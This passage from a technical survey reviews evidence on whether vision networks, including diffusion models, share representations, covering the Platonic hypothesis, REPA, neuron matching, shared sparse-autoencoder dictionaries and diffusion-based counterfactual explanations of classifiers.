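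### The Platonic and Aristotelian hypotheses

If all capable networks learned the same representation, a finding from a diffusion model should hold in a good classifier without much further testing. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes something similar, that networks trained with different objectives, and even on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's theory that physical objects are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

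Huh and colleagues' best-known evidence comes from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models. More capable language models shared more neighbours with vision models such as DINOv2. However, the overlap reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis on 204 pairs of vision and language models, with and without calibration. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A form of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models matched on which items were close but not on how close they were. They therefore proposed a narrower hypothesis, that networks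 converge on shared local neighbourhoods, and called it "Aristotelian" because Aristotle wrote about relations between things.

Koepke and colleagues object that these neighbourhoods are not very local. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 images are the closest 1%, and in such a small collection the nearest match for a photograph of a car may be any other car. With millions of images, the vision model's nearest match is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption that names the same model of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million images while keeping k = 10, the overlap between DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable when k grew with the collection to remain at 1% of its size. This suggests that the two models share broad categories but little fine detail.

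Overlap falls less when both networks receive images, as diffusion models and classifiers do. In the same experiment, pairs with the same kind of input, such as DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62. Shi and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in the number of images still cuts the overlap by about 38% for a typical pair of vision models, compared with about 73% for a vision model and a language model. They attribute at least part of the fall to the measure, because a fixed k covers shorter distances as the collection grows. None of the vision models in these studies was a diffusion model.

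The other half of the Aristotelian claim, that the overall layout does not converge, is also in dispute. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Gröger and colleagues' local and global measures differed in more than scale. The local measure used only the identity of the neighbours, while the global measures used distances. The paper introduces a global measure that does not compare distances. It finds each network's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and counts the links that two networks share. This overlap still rose with model ability after calibration. The trend weakened when the lengths of the shared links also had to agree, and requiring distances to agree weakened the trend for local neighbours too. On this view, networks converge on the relations between items at every scale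 but differ in the distances.

However, a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared, so the new measure is largely neighbour overlap. They also doubt that the trend in CKA has disappeared. The calibration threshold follows the layer with the highest chance level, and in some model families this level grows with model size at least as fast as CKA does. Calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85 among the LLaMA-1 language models, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 among the Pythia models. When they fixed the layer in advance instead of searching for the best one, the trend in CKA kept its direction after calibration in all four families they tested.

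Even neighbour overlap is sensitive to how the activations are normalised. In one of those families, a simpler normalisation reversed its trend from 0.84 to −0.92, and that of CKA from 0.70 to −1.00. Two of the families contain only three models, so a trend within one family is weak evidence either way. There is good evidence that capable networks share broad categories, but not that they share enough to make testing a particular target unnecessary.

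*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) suggests why two networks might agree on which images are neighbours but not on the distances between them. In its model, each item has a few attributes, and every good network represents these attributes as directions, but the weights given to them differ between networks. Two images that share many attributes are then close in every network, while the exact distance depends on the weights. As evidence, Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a range of models and found that the sparse features often agreed more across models than the original activations did. If this explanation is right, some individual concepts may transfer better than a low overall score suggests, which is a reason to match single neurons and concepts as well as whole layers.

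### Joining the latent spaces of generative models

In *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, Badrinath, Bhalla and colleagues (2024) make the most direct claim that findings about a diffusion model can apply to other models. They took five image generators trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and joined their latent spaces in pairs. The five were a diffusion model, two autoencoders (a VAE and a VQ-VAE), a GAN (a single-pass generator like StyleGAN) and a normalizing flow, which turns noise into an image through reversible steps.

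For each pair, they fitted a linear map from one model's latent vectors to the other's on 9,000 images and tested it on 100. They could then pass a face through one model's encoder, the map and the other model's decoder. They fitted the map to reproduce the other model's latent vectors, whereas Bansal and colleagues fitted theirs to perform a task. The diffusion model has no encoder of this kind, so they used its noised latent, which has 12,288 numbers for a 64 × 64 image, compared with 512 for the GAN and the VAE.

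The flow and the VQ-VAE worked well as encoders for the other models. The diffusion model's noised latent was barely better than a "random encoder", which assigned each face an arbitrary vector. The VAE did about as badly, because its encoding loses much of the image. Badrinath and colleagues explain that the noised latent is a heavily noised picture, not a true encoding. Linear probes on it also did poorly. Consistent with this, Preechakul and colleagues found that blending two noised latents gives a face that resembles neither person. Some information still transferred, mostly about gender and heavy make-up.

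Badrinath and colleagues nevertheless write that edit directions, unsafe regions and areas of bias "can be mapped onto any other model via a simple linear map". For edit directions, the logic is sound as long as the map is good. An edit adds a vector d to a latent vector z, and for a linear map M,

M(z + d) − M(z) = M(d)

If M maps both the original and the edited face to the right place, then M(d) is the correct edit in the other model. But M maps hardly any faces to the right place from the diffusion model's noised latent, so there is little reason to expect M(d) to be correct, except perhaps for edits related to gender.

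A second problem is that the 9,000 training images can span at most 9,000 of the 12,288 dimensions. Ridge regression, their fitting method, sends anything outside that span to zero, so more than a quarter of the dimensions contribute nothing to the mapped edit. The noise is probably the bigger obstacle, though, because the flow has the same number of dimensions and still worked well.

Unsafe regions are harder to map between models than directions. A linear map from 12,288 numbers to 512 sends many different points to the same point, so it could send a safe image and an unsafe one to the same place. The experiment couldn't have detected this because CelebA's labels describe attributes such as smiling, not unsafe content. Badrinath and colleagues didn't transfer any edits between models. Their results make it plausible that an edit to a face could transfer from the flow to the VQ-VAE, but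 are evidence against the same claim for the noised latent. Transferring a safety edit would need its own test.

The failure doesn't extend to the rest of the diffusion model. Badrinath and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with the bottleneck activations in which Kwon and colleagues found their edit directions, which would be a much fairer test.

### Training a diffusion model to match DINOv2

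In *Representation Alignment for Generation*, Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024) compared the internal activations of SiT, a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet, with those of DINOv2, an encoder that learns general features from images without labels. They measured similarity with CKNNA, a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of images that are neighbours in both networks. SiT was more similar to DINOv2 than MAE, an encoder that learns by filling in hidden patches of an image, but less similar than MoCov3, which learns general features without labels as DINOv2 does. Alignment improved with larger models and longer training, but was still weak after 7 million training steps. A linear probe on SiT's best layer, the 20th of 28, also did much worse than one on DINOv2.

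They then trained new diffusion transformers to resemble DINOv2, a method they call REPA. The diffusion model receives a noisy image and DINOv2 receives the clean version. For each patch n, a small trainable network g converts the diffusion model's activations hₙ at an early layer into a vector, which should point in the same direction as DINOv2's vector yₙ for that patch. The loss to minimise is

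L = L_denoising − λ · average over n of cos(yₙ, g(hₙ))

where cos is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and λ is typically 0.5. DINOv2 stays frozen throughout.

The effect on the largest SiT model was substantial. The usual measure of image quality, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower score is better.

| Training steps | FID, ordinary training | FID, with REPA |
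|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 17.2 | 7.9 |
| 1 million | not reported | 6.4 |
| 4 million | not reported | 5.9 |
| 7 million | 8.3 | not reported |

With REPA, the model did better after 400,000 steps than the ordinary one did after 7 million, hence the figure of a 17.5-fold speed-up. Alignment with encoders other than DINOv2 also helped. In a smaller SiT model with 24 layers, the FID was 18.8 with ordinary training, 12.5 with alignment to MAE, 11.0 with alignment to CLIP, and about 10 with alignment to DINOv2.

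Closer resemblance to an encoder doesn't always mean better images. In the 24-layer model, moving the alignment from layer 8 to layer 16 raised the accuracy of a linear probe from 68.1% to 71.1% but worsened the FID from 10.0 to 12.1. Yu and colleagues suggest that the layers after the aligned one need to be free to produce fine detail.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REPA Works Until It Doesn't*, found that the benefit also disappears as training continues. At each stage of training, they compared the weight changes that would improve denoising with those that would improve alignment. At low noise levels, the two pointed in similar directions for the first 200,000 steps, were nearly unrelated until about 400,000, and then began to oppose each other. Removing the alignment loss after 400,000 steps gave better images than keeping it, but removing it after 100,000 gave worse ones. The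 FID in the table keeps improving up to 4 million steps, so REPA doesn't make the model deteriorate, but later progress is slower than it could be.

Their explanation is that DINOv2 discards fine detail that a generator has to produce. When they gave DINOv2 blurred images, the early gains were almost the same, so DINOv2 seems to help mainly by providing coarse structure. *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same conflict more generally: a network has to ignore small changes in pixels to recognise an image, but be sensitive to them to generate one.

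Wang and colleagues turned this into a training schedule that aligns attention maps as well as activations, then stops aligning them. After 250,000 steps, the model reached an FID of 8.39, about the same as ordinary training after 7 million steps, which they call a 28-fold speed-up. Stopping can't have contributed to that result, because the alignment had only just ended. The later results are more relevant, although they still combine the effects of aligning attention maps and stopping. With the standard techniques for improving samples, the model matched REPA's best FID of 1.42 after 500 passes through the data instead of 800.

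Developers of other models have adopted early stopping. According to the technical report *Motif-Video 2B* (2026), the video generator's developers aligned it with the video encoder V-JEPA 2.0 while training on images and low-resolution video. They turned the alignment off when they moved to 360p because earlier findings showed that alignment becomes counterproductive.

REPA shows that a diffusion transformer can have early layers that resemble DINOv2 and still generate good images, but not that diffusion models and image encoders naturally represent images alike. The size of the speed-up suggests that ordinary training is slow to produce such layers, because a model that already had them would gain little from the extra loss. The evidence about natural alignment comes from the models trained without REPA, in which alignment was growing but weak.

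REPA also complicates later comparisons. If a researcher finds the same concept in DINOv2 and in a generator trained to imitate it, the concept may come from that training, just as the meaning of "smiling" came from CLIP in the experiments of Kwon and colleagues. Aligning the generator with a different encoder helps only partly, since vision encoders resemble one another. A cleaner test would use a diffusion model trained without alignment. REPA also transfers knowledge from the encoder to the diffusion model, the opposite of the direction the DeMeTeR hypothesis requires.

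## Matching single neurons and concepts across networks

A similarity score for two whole layers doesn't show which concepts the networks share. If a diffusion model has a feature for dog faces, for example, the score doesn't show whether a classifier has a matching feature, or where it is. Researchers have looked for such matches among single neurons and among the entries of learned dictionaries, but only the work on neurons appears to have included diffusion models so far.

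### Rosetta Neurons

Amil Dravid and three collaborators introduced a way to match neurons in *Rosetta Neurons* (2023). The name refers to the Rosetta Stone, whose parallel texts let scholars decipher Egyptian hieroglyphs. The procedure needs no labels and no training:

1. Run the same images through both networks. If one of them is a generator, record its activations while it draws the images, then give the finished images to the other network.
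2. For every neuron, record an activation map, which holds the neuron's value at each position in the image. Networks divide images into grids of different sizes, so interpolate the maps to a common grid.
3. For every pair of neurons u and v, one from each network, compute the Pearson correlation over all positions in all images.
4. Keep a pair only if v is the neuron most correlated with u, and u is the neuron most correlated with v.

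The correlation is

r(u, v) = average of (u − μᵤ)(v − μᵥ) / (σᵤσᵥ)

where μ is a neuron's mean and σ its standard deviation. Dividing by σ means that a neuron with values between 0 and 1 can match one with values between 0 and 50. The mutual condition in the last step removes one-sided matches. For example, a neuron for grass may correlate best with a neuron for green things in the other network, but the green neuron may have a better partner elsewhere. The rule sets no minimum correlation, however, so a match is the best available pair and not necessarily a close one.

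The generators in *Rosetta Neurons* were GANs, and the other networks included a classifier, CLIP and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. The procedure typically found about 50 concepts per dataset, using 1,600 generated images and a looser rule that accepted any of a neuron's five nearest neighbours as a match. Some concepts were objects or parts of objects, such as a fish or a hand. Others were contours or shading, which a search based on labels would have missed.

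The matched neurons could also be used to control the generator. Dravid's team ran a photograph through the other networks, then searched for the generator input that best reproduced the matched neurons' activation maps. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, adding this goal to the usual one raised reconstruction accuracy from 13.99 to 15.42 decibels, or about 28% less squared error. The matched neurons therefore carry usable information from an image encoder to a generator, which is the same direction as in REPA.

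### Shared neurons in diffusion transformers

Three years later, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) applied the procedure to diffusion models. Its results are the most direct evidence so far that single neurons in diffusion models have counterparts in other vision networks. The paper compared one-step diffusion transformers, which generate an image in a single pass, with OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP), DINOv2 and Pixio (an encoder that learns by filling in hidden parts of images). Model sizes ranged from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters, or 40,000 to 600,000 neurons.

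For each pair of a diffusion model and an encoder of similar size, the diffusion model generated 50,000 images, spread evenly over the 1,000 ImageNet categories, and the encoder then processed them. A one-step model runs the network only once, so there is no need to choose a noise level. But using one leaves open whether a model that denoises in many steps would give the same result, and at which noise level.

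The number of shared neurons grew with the size of the networks, but more slowly than the networks themselves. It followed a power law,

shared neurons = c · N^α

where N is the average number of neurons in the two networks and the exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. At an exponent of 0.6, ten times as many neurons give 10^0.6, or about four, times as many shared ones. The shared neurons' portion of the network therefore falls to 4/10, or 40%, of what it was. If they made up 10% of the small network, they would make up only 4% of the large one. Larger models thus offer more matches to work with, but a growing part of each network has no single-neuron counterpart in the other.

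The curves fit the data closely, with an R² of about 0.99, but each has few points, three sizes for DINOv2 and five each for OpenCLIP and Pixio. The two largest diffusion models also come from different families than the smaller ones. The evidence for growth is fairly convincing, but the exact exponent is less certain.

Two controls make it unlikely that the matching procedure produced the growth in matches. Untrained networks had few matches, and the number didn't rise systematically with size. When Dravid and colleagues shuffled the image positions for one of two trained networks, so that the two networks' activations no longer referred to the same content, only about 20 to 100 matches remained. The law did not hold for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, whose number of matches showed no clear trend. Dravid and colleagues suspect the cause is a change in training that pushes DINOv3's intermediate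 activations to match statistics from earlier in training. A researcher with a new target should therefore count its matches rather than rely on the law.

Their explanation is that networks have more features to represent than neurons to represent them with. In their mathematical model, the feature ranked r in importance has weight r^−β, with β above 1, and a score sᵣ for how far that feature dominates its best neuron. The scores maximise

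sum over r of r^−β · log(1 + sᵣ), with the sum of all sᵣ at most κN

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that making a feature's neuron cleaner helps less and less. The solution is sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features up to rank r₀, and zero for the rest, which remain mixed together. To use up the budget κN, r₀ has to grow in proportion to N^(1/β). The number of features clean enough to match across networks grows at the same rate, so an exponent of 0.6 corresponds to a β of about 1.7. Since β is free, the model can fit any exponent below 1, and the power law alone is weak support for it.

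The model also makes the riskier prediction that, as networks get larger, shared neurons respond more cleanly to single visual features while other neurons respond to more of a mix. To test this, Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron, with maps of where the neuron was active, and asked whether one visual feature explained them all. In OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and the diffusion models, the proportion of neurons with a single explanation rose with network size among shared neurons and fell among the rest.

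GPT-5.4 is an imperfect judge. It correctly predicted which of ten new images would activate a neuron 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Whether a neuron has one meaning or several also depends partly on what counts as a concept. A neuron for cats and dogs has one meaning if "mammal" counts and two if it doesn't. But these problems affect shared and unshared neurons alike, so they don't easily explain why the two groups differ.

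The result suggests that the neurons easiest to match are also the easiest to name. Correlation shows only that matched neurons respond to the same things, not that they have the same effect in both networks. A stronger test would change a matched neuron in the diffusion model and its partner in the encoder, and check whether the generated image and the encoder's output change in corresponding ways.

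### Generated images as test data

Dravid and colleagues used generated images because a generator's activations are available only while it generates. The encoders, however, learned mostly from real photographs and might respond differently to generated ones. To estimate the effect, the team matched OpenCLIP with DINOv2 using real images and then generated ones. Generated images gave about 93% as many matches, and the two sets of matches had a Jaccard overlap (shared matches divided by all distinct matches) of about 0.8. These figures imply that for every 100 matches found with real images, about 86 were also found with generated images, along with about 7 new ones.

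This is reassuring about the encoders, but the check couldn't include the diffusion model itself. Generated images also contain only what the generator can draw, so a target neuron for anything else has nothing to respond to and will seem to have no counterpart. For example, a generator of everyday photographs would be a poor tool for matching neurons in a network that reads lung scans. Researchers who probe ordinary diffusion models often feed them real photographs with noise added, and this would probably work for matching neurons too.

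### One dictionary for several networks

A concept can be spread over many neurons, and one neuron can respond to several unrelated things, so matching individual neurons misses some of what two networks share. Sparse autoencoders separate these mixtures into dictionary entries. But if the two networks' dictionaries are trained separately, entry 12 in one does not correspond to entry 12 in the other.

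Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one sparse autoencoder for several networks at once. Each network i has its own encoder Eᵢ, which turns its activations aᵢ into a short list of active entries, and its own decoder Dⱼ turns such a list back into activations for network j. The list itself, called the code, has the same format for all of them. At each training step, the method picks one network i at random, encodes its activations, and uses the resulting code to reconstruct the activations of every network:

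loss = sum over j of ‖aⱼ − Dⱼ(Eᵢ(aᵢ))‖

If, for example, entry 12 is active when DINOv2 processes a dog's face, it lowers another network's loss only when that network's decoder also turns entry 12 into activations typical of dogs' faces. Training therefore pushes each entry towards one meaning shared by all the networks.

Thasarathan and colleagues trained a dictionary of 6,144 entries on the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP (which learns from images and captions, as CLIP does) and a ViT (a transformer trained to classify ImageNet images). More than 1,000 entries were active about equally often in all three networks. To check whether entries also responded to the same images, the researchers measured co-firing, in which an entry is active in all three networks at the same place in the same image. For roughly the top 100 entries, 50–80% of activations were co-firings. The averages were much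 lower, at 27% for DINOv2, 33% for the ViT and 34% for SigLIP.

Some entries were active almost exclusively in DINOv2. They responded to geometry, such as lines converging towards a vanishing point, scenes tilted to the left or right, and the top faces of boxes. Thasarathan and colleagues attribute this to DINOv2's training, which rewards consistency between different views and crops of an image. If that is right, a concept found in one good encoder may be missing from another.

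They also compared the dictionary with ordinary sparse autoencoders, each trained on a single network. Between 23% (SigLIP) and 38% (the ViT) of the universal entries had a close counterpart (cosine similarity above 0.5) in that network's own autoencoder, compared with none for random vectors. They suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. But two ordinary autoencoders trained on the same network also differ from each other, so one would need to know how much those two overlap before concluding that joint training made the difference.

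None of these networks was a diffusion model, and no later shared dictionary for vision models appears to include one. The most recent, from *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026), covers a ViT, SigLIP, DINOv2 and the convolutional network ConvNeXt. It has one set of dictionary vectors for all the networks, plus a private set for each to capture what the others lack, whereas the universal autoencoder keeps a separate decoder for each network. For the ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2, the shared vectors alone explained 54% of the variance in the activations, and adding the private ones raised this to 60%. The training loss favours the shared vectors, so the small private contribution isn't a neutral measure of how much the networks differ.

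The more useful test for transfer is on CLIP, which Zhu and Luo had left out of training. The shared vectors still explained about half of the variance in CLIP's activations. The same test on a diffusion model would show how much of that model's content such a dictionary can express.

Work on diffusion models has come close to matching concepts across networks. *SharedSAE* also uses a shared dictionary, but only across the parts of a single diffusion model. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained separate sparse autoencoders on several networks, including DINOv2, CLIP and Stable Diffusion, but did not match their entries. For Stable Diffusion they used the text encoder, which processes the prompt and does no denoising. Their results show that the method works on several kinds of network, but they do not show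 that it finds the same concepts in them.

### Are the shared concepts the important ones?

If shared concepts accounted for most of each network's activations, transferring only those concepts would still explain much of the network. Thasarathan and colleagues found some support for this: entries that co-fired more often tended to contribute more to reconstructing the activations, with a correlation of 0.63, or 0.89 among entries that co-fired at least 1,000 times. However, an entry that is active on many images has more chances to co-fire, and it also tends to have a higher average activation, which determines its measured importance. Some of the correlation would therefore appear even if sharing and importance were unrelated.

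Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) found no such link in a much larger comparison, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, which covered 162 vision models and 22,248 photographs of objects. For each model, they computed how similarly it represented every pair of images and broke this table of similarities into 50 dimensions, each of which gives every image a score. They then matched the dimensions across models and measured each dimension's universality, which is its average agreement with its counterparts in the other 161 models, corrected for chance. Universality had almost no correlation (0.01) with how much a dimension contributed to its model's table of similarities.

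Fifty dimensions give a much coarser description than 6,144 dictionary entries, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. But Mahner and colleagues have better evidence on this point, because their universality score doesn't just count activations. An explanation built only from shared concepts may therefore leave out much of what a particular network represents.

Dimensions shared across models tend to be easy to name. People who looked at the top images for each dimension found no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4% of the most universal ones. About 80% of the most universal dimensions grouped images by meaning, such as animals or food, sometimes together with appearance. The highest universality score was only 0.54, whereas repeated analyses of the same model typically agreed at 0.84, so the imperfect agreement between models is partly due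 to real differences between them. The model's architecture, training data, training objective, size and accuracy did not explain which dimensions were universal. The models included classifiers, self-supervised encoders and image–text encoders, but apparently no diffusion models.

### Carrying labels from one model to another

Once two networks share a dictionary, a name found for a concept in one can label it in the other, so someone would need to name each concept only once. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) presents a method that aims to make shared entries reliable enough for this and extends them to text. The researchers trained it on DINOv2 and on CLIP's image and text encoders, using captioned photographs.

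The universal autoencoder selects active entries separately for each network. SPARC instead adds up the networks' scores for each entry, and only the entries with the highest totals can be active in any network's code for that image. Each code must also help reconstruct the other networks' activations. To test whether an entry had the same meaning in every network, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues took the 50 images that most activated it in each network and compared their labels. A score of 1 means that the labels were identical.

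| Method | Choice of active entries | Reconstructs other networks | Label agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | joint | yes | 0.80 |
| SPARC variant | joint | no | 0.73 |
| SPARC variant | separate | yes | 0.26 |
| SPARC variant | separate | no | 0.17 |
| Universal sparse autoencoder | separate | yes | 0.22 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from choosing entries jointly, which raises the score partly by construction. For each image, the joint choice makes the same entries available to DINOv2 and CLIP, so an entry's top images in both networks come from the same pool. The score of 0.80 is good evidence that the entries are consistent enough to carry labels, but it doesn't measure how far the two networks agree by themselves.

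The universal autoencoder's low score may also be partly due to how its training went in this experiment. It explained only 11% of the variance in DINOv2's activations, although in Thasarathan and colleagues' own experiment it reconstructed DINOv2's activations better than any other network's.

SPARC can use an object's name to locate it with DINOv2, which was trained without text, but only roughly. In a test, the highlighted regions overlapped the true outlines with an average score of 0.143, where 1 is perfect. CLIP, which was built to relate images to text, scored 0.157 without any dictionary, and a specialised object detector scored 0.305.

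In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) describe VISTA, a method that takes concept names from a language model. They started with text sparse autoencoders whose entries already had descriptions, such as "terms and concepts related to birds". They connected an image encoder to the language model through a linear map, as LLaVA does, and trained only this map. They trained it to help the language model answer questions about images and to produce activations that the text autoencoder could reconstruct well.

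With DINOv2 and a small Gemma language model, this constraint roughly tripled how often one of the three most active entries had a description that matched the image. Whether entries were active in the right place depended heavily on the encoder. The share of the strongest activations that fell on the object described was 93% for DINOv2, 70% for I-JEPA, another encoder trained without labels, and 20% for CLIP.

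Kravets and colleagues then edited the image's representation inside the language model. To replace a cat with a dog, they added the direction for "dog" at the positions where the cat was, and the model described a dog on a couch. They scored each edit from 0 to 2, with 2 for a successful edit that added no false details. VISTA averaged 1.43 for removing objects and 1.46 for replacing them, while the best methods that edited the image encoder's features scored 1.06 and 0.99. Without the autoencoder constraint, the same edits scored only 0.22 and 0.06.

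These edits show that the borrowed names have the expected effect on the language model, but not that DINOv2 contained the same concepts in the same form, because the researchers trained the map to make its output fit the text dictionary. The dictionary also limits what VISTA can name. Kravets and colleagues acknowledge that a rare visual concept may activate a broader entry, and something like DINOv2's sensitivity to converging lines may have no good entry.

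VISTA's method could be adapted to take labels from a diffusion model, though neither VISTA nor SPARC does this. Tinaz and colleagues have named many features in Stable Diffusion. One could train a linear map from a classifier's activations into their dictionary, then check on new images whether the names fit. As with VISTA, success would show that the classifier's information can be expressed in the diffusion model's concepts, but not that the classifier itself uses them.

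### When a concept seems to be missing

Suppose a researcher finds a feature for spectacles in a diffusion model, but finds none with a sparse autoencoder trained on a classifier. The feature may be missing only because of the autoencoder's random initialization, so its absence doesn't establish that the classifier fails to represent spectacles.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in these starting numbers, known as the seed. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 entries and were trained on activations from one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared under different seeds. If the same figure applied to the spectacles example, a second autoencoder trained on the same diffusion model would miss 70% of the first one's features. Failing to find the spectacles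 feature in the classifier is therefore weak evidence that the two networks differ. The problem was worse for TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of entries active. SPARC and the universal autoencoder are both of this type.

Later studies found that the percentage depends heavily on the settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable across seeds when 64 entries could be active at once, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. Most of this evidence comes from language models, so the figures for vision networks may differ.

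Training several autoencoders on the classifier helps, but less than it would if each had an independent chance of finding the feature. With independent chances of 30%, five autoencoders would all miss it 17% of the time, but in practice some features reappear under nearly every seed and others hardly ever do. A sensible first step is to train a second autoencoder on the diffusion model and check that the feature reappears there. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that six statistics from a single training run can also predict which features are stable, with an AUROC of 0.87.

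Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while a single unstable one has little effect. But groups of unstable features often span the same few directions under every seed, so they are not simply noise. Each autoencoder divides those directions up differently. The classifier might therefore represent spectacles as a mixture of two entries, neither of which a person would recognize as spectacles. Detecting this would require comparing the directions that groups of entries span, not just individual entries.

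Better training may reduce the problem. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports a method that improved agreement between seeds for both TopK and ordinary autoencoders. Claims of stability need checking, though. An earlier proposal, the archetypal sparse autoencoder, seemed to give nearly the same dictionary every time, but *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes this to all the runs having started from the same dictionary. The comparison therefore didn't test whether different starting points would converge.

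Instability matters much less for a claim that both networks have a concept. If each network has a feature that responds to spectacles on new images, it doesn't matter that a dictionary trained with another seed might have missed it. A claim that a concept is absent needs a test that doesn't depend on one dictionary, and the simplest is a linear probe. A probe trained on labelled photographs can find spectacles even if the information is spread over many dictionary entries, so failure at every layer would be much stronger evidence that the classifier lacks the concept. DINOv2's geometric concepts need the same check because they come from a single shared dictionary. Probing SigLIP for vanishing points would show whether it really lacks that concept.

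## Explaining a classifier by editing images in a diffusion model's latent space

A probe or a matched dictionary entry can show that a classifier represents a concept, but not that the concept affects its decisions. A more direct test is to change the concept in an image and see whether the prediction changes. If a classifier switches from "young" to "old" when a face gains wrinkles and nothing else changes, then wrinkles affect its predictions. Diffusion models are useful for this test because they can make the edited images look like real photographs.

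### The counterfactual loss

A counterfactual explanation has to change the prediction while changing the image as little as possible. Suppose that a classifier gives an image x a positive score f(x) when it predicts "young" and a negative one when it predicts "old". Sobieski and Biecek combine the two aims in the usual way, by looking for an edited image x̃ that minimises the counterfactual loss

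L(x̃) = f(x̃) + λ · s(x, x̃)

Here s is a perceptual distance, usually LPIPS, and λ sets how strongly the loss penalizes visible changes. If λ is too large, the loss is lowest when the image is almost unchanged, so the prediction stays the same.

This formula does not require the edited image to be realistic. Minimising it by changing pixels directly usually produces an adversarial perturbation, a faint noise-like pattern that changes the prediction although a person sees the same picture. Such a pattern shows that the classifier is fragile, whereas a counterfactual should show which visible features affect its decision. A generative model helps to distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial perturbations by limiting the search to images it can produce.

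The separation isn't perfect, because a realistic image can still carry a faint pattern. To catch such cases, *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) trains a second classifier from scratch to imitate the first. It counts a flip only if both predictions change, since a pattern tailored to the first network's weights should usually fail on the second.

### From classifier gradients to inputs and outputs

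DiME (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) was the first diffusion method for this task. It adds noise to a photograph, stopping partway, and then denoises it while the classifier's gradient nudges each step towards the other class. The classifier learned from clean images, so its gradient on a noisy one is unreliable. At every step, DiME therefore finishes the denoising to get a clean image on which to compute the gradient. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *MaskDiME* that the number of denoiser runs therefore grows with the square of the number of steps. With 60 steps, the denoiser runs 60 + 59 + … + 1 times, or about 1,800.

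The same three researchers followed it with ACE in 2023. ACE starts from an adversarial attack on the classifier, but passes the changes through a diffusion model to make them more meaningful. It then keeps the regions that changed most and uses the diffusion model to blend them into the original photograph. Both methods need the classifier's gradients, so they can't explain a classifier available only through a website or an API.

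Their third method, TiME (2024), needs access only to the classifier's inputs and outputs. It learns new "words" (text embeddings) for Stable Diffusion. One word captures the general look of the classifier's training data, and another captures the images that received a particular prediction. TiME then regenerates a photograph with the first word while steering away from the second. However, it needs a large set of images like those the classifier was trained on. Sobieski and Biecek used 20,000 when they ran it on CelebA.

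Diffusion guidance can also be used to study parts of a network. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski et al., 2024) describes how DiG-IN (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2024) steers Stable Diffusion for this purpose. If the objective is a neuron's activation instead of a class score, the generated images show what the neuron responds to. This could help with naming neurons, because the images don't have to exist in a dataset already. The objective can also be the disagreement between two classifiers, in which case the images show where their decisions differ.

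Methods that follow gradients seem especially prone to adversarial flips. For a blond-hair classifier, Bender and Morik found that only 20% of DiME's edits and 26.5% of ACE's changed the predictions of both the original classifier and its imitation. On other face tasks, the two methods change the original classifier's prediction about 95% of the time. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the hair classifier was trained on data in which hair colour nearly always matched gender.

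### Global Counterfactual Directions

Preechakul and colleagues had found directions in the diffusion autoencoder's semantic code that change one attribute, such as a smile, in any face. Sobieski and Biecek asked whether the code also contains directions that change a given classifier's decision for any image. Their method, Global Counterfactual Directions (2024), searches for them with a single source photograph and without the classifier's gradients:

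1. Encode the source image as a semantic code z of 512 numbers and an inverted noise image. The noise stays fixed from here on.
2. Add random vectors to z, drawn from a ball of radius r, and decode each result into a variation of the photograph.
3. Give every variation to the classifier and record its score, along with the variation's LPIPS distance from the source.
4. Train a small proxy network with five layers to predict these two numbers from the code alone.
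5. Compute the gradient of the proxy's counterfactual loss at z. This is the g-direction, and moving against it lowers the loss fastest.
6. Compute the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and its eigenvectors. These h-directions are the ones along which the loss curves most, and they are at right angles to one another.
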